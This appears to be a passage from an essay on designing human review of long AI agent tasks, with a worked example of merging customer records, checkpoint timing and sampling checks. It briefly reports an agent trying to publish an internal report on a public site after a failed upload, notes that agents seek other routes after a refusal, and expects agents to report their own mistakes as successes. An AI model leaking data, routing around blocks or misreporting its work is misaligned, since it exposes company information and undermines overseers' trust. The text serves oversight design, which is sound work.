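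Yan assigned people to groups at random at first but then recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, which weakens the comparison. Eighteen prompts in an experiment of about 11 minutes may also be too few to produce the fatigue of a working day. The result is still evidence against the assumption that cutting the number of prompts will by itself improve the remaining decisions.

None of these experiments compared people who knew when an approval was coming with people who did not. Changing the number of approvals also changed how much work each one covered, so the benefits of checkpoints cannot be attributed to foreknowledge.

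### A four-hour task

Suppose an agent has to merge duplicate entries in a company's customer records. It works through 40 batches of six minutes each, and gets each batch right 98 per cent of the time. As in the model by Zhou and colleagues, an error spoils every later batch until somebody catches it. If the reviews are *n* batches apart and *p* is the chance of getting a batch right, the expected number of batches to redo after each review is

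(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*²) + … + (1 − *p*ⁿ).

With one review at the end, this comes to 12.8 batches, or 77 minutes, of repeated work. The table adds the time the agent spends waiting for reviews. It assumes that the reviewer catches every error and that the agent gets the work right the second time.

| Reviews | Repeated work | Total delay, 15 s per review | Total delay, 5 min per review |
|---|---|---|---|
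| 1, at the end | 77 min | 77 min | 82 min |
| 4, every ten batches | 25 min | 26 min | 45 min |
| 40, every batch | 5 min | 15 min | 205 min |

Reviewing every batch is fastest if each review takes less than about 33 seconds, including the time it takes to notice the prompt. Four reviews are the best of these options if each takes between 33 seconds and about 17 minutes. A reviewer who sits at the screen all afternoon could finish each one in 15 seconds, but she is also the most likely to be approving by habit after the thirtieth batch. A reviewer with other work could hardly respond that fast, but she could do four reviews on time if she knew roughly when to expect them, and the agent would then spend little time waiting.

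The choice is clearer if the reviewer has seen none of the work. Anthropic mentions a company, Nuro, whose agents run overnight and leave finished work for people to review in the morning. In a similar arrangement, the customer records might be ready at eight o'clock, and a colleague who was not involved would have to decide whether the agent may delete the originals.

Step-by-step review would not help her much. She was asleep for the first 39 steps, and she cannot decide whether to approve deleting the old records without knowing whether the merge went well. Reading the whole log would be slow, and participants in the checkpoint experiment felt lost even when they had to find an error among 16 or fewer steps.

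The evening before, the operator could learn when the decision is due and what it will depend on. In the morning she would need the original request, the plan, any departures from it, the number of records before and after the merge, and a list of what she could not undo. She would need more than the agent's own summary, because an agent that merged two different people by mistake will probably report the merge as a success. Checking the merged records only against that summary would not reveal the mistake.

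She could instead compare a random sample with the originals. If the agent made 2,000 merges and 2 per cent were wrong, the chance of finding at least one bad merge in a sample of 50 would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

With a sample of 150, it would be about 95 per cent. Checking the sample would take perhaps an hour or two, but would tell her far more than approving 40 batches unread. A sample would probably miss a single disastrous merge, so she should also check the largest customers separately.

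An agent can still cause harm overnight, even if it prepares its work for the user to review in the morning. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. If the user had been asleep, the safest default would have been to keep the report private and continue only with work that did not depend on the upload. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a refusal, so refusing one action may not be enough. The rule therefore has to forbid sending the report outside the company by any means, not just by the particular command.

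An early review would also help. If whoever requested the work checked the first batch before going home, a misunderstanding about what counts as a duplicate would spoil six minutes of work instead of four hours. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents avoid irreversible steps where possible. If the agent moved the old records to an archive for a month, the colleague could approve the merged version at eight o'clock and still restore a customer's details if the customer rang to complain at noon.
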